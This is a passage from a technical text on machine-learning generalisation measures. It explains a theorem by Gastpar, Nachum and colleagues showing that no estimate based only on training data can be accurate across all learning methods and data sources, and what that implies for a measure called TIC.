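Other generalisation measures share TIC's difficulty with training data. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that when a model is flexible enough relative to the number of examples, no estimate based only on the training set and the learned function can be accurate for every learning method and every source of data.

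Suppose there are 100 possible images, and a network is trained on 50 of them and fits all 50 labels. In one case it also predicts the other 50 labels correctly, so its error over the 100 images is 0. In another, the true labels of the other 50 are independent coin flips, so its error is about 25%. The training set and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error computed from them must be the same too. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points in each.

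The theorem turns this into a bound for any class of functions that can fit every labelling of some set of inputs at least twice as large as the training set. If an estimator is accurate when the learning method happens to output the right function, it must be off by about ⅛ or more in roughly half of the other combinations of method and data. The theorem doesn't apply to estimates that use a validation set, because a validation set supplies new labels.

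Knowing the learning method helps, but Gastpar and colleagues show that it doesn't remove the problem. If a method learns some problems well from few examples, there are other problems on which it fails after seeing very similar training data. In one example with 11 possible labels, even an estimator with a complete description of the method has at most a 60% chance of coming within 0.45 of the true error, compared with 50% for guessing.

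These results concern what can happen across all sources of data, including arbitrary labellings that do not arise in practice. Gastpar and colleagues allow that sharpness might work well for SGD from random initial weights, and that accuracy in every possible case may be the wrong requirement. The theorems also concern the size of the error rather than τ. Given these theorems, anyone who offers TIC, or any other measure, as an accurate estimate from training data should state which data and training methods it is meant for. The condition "close to the NTK regime" restricts the method but not the labels.
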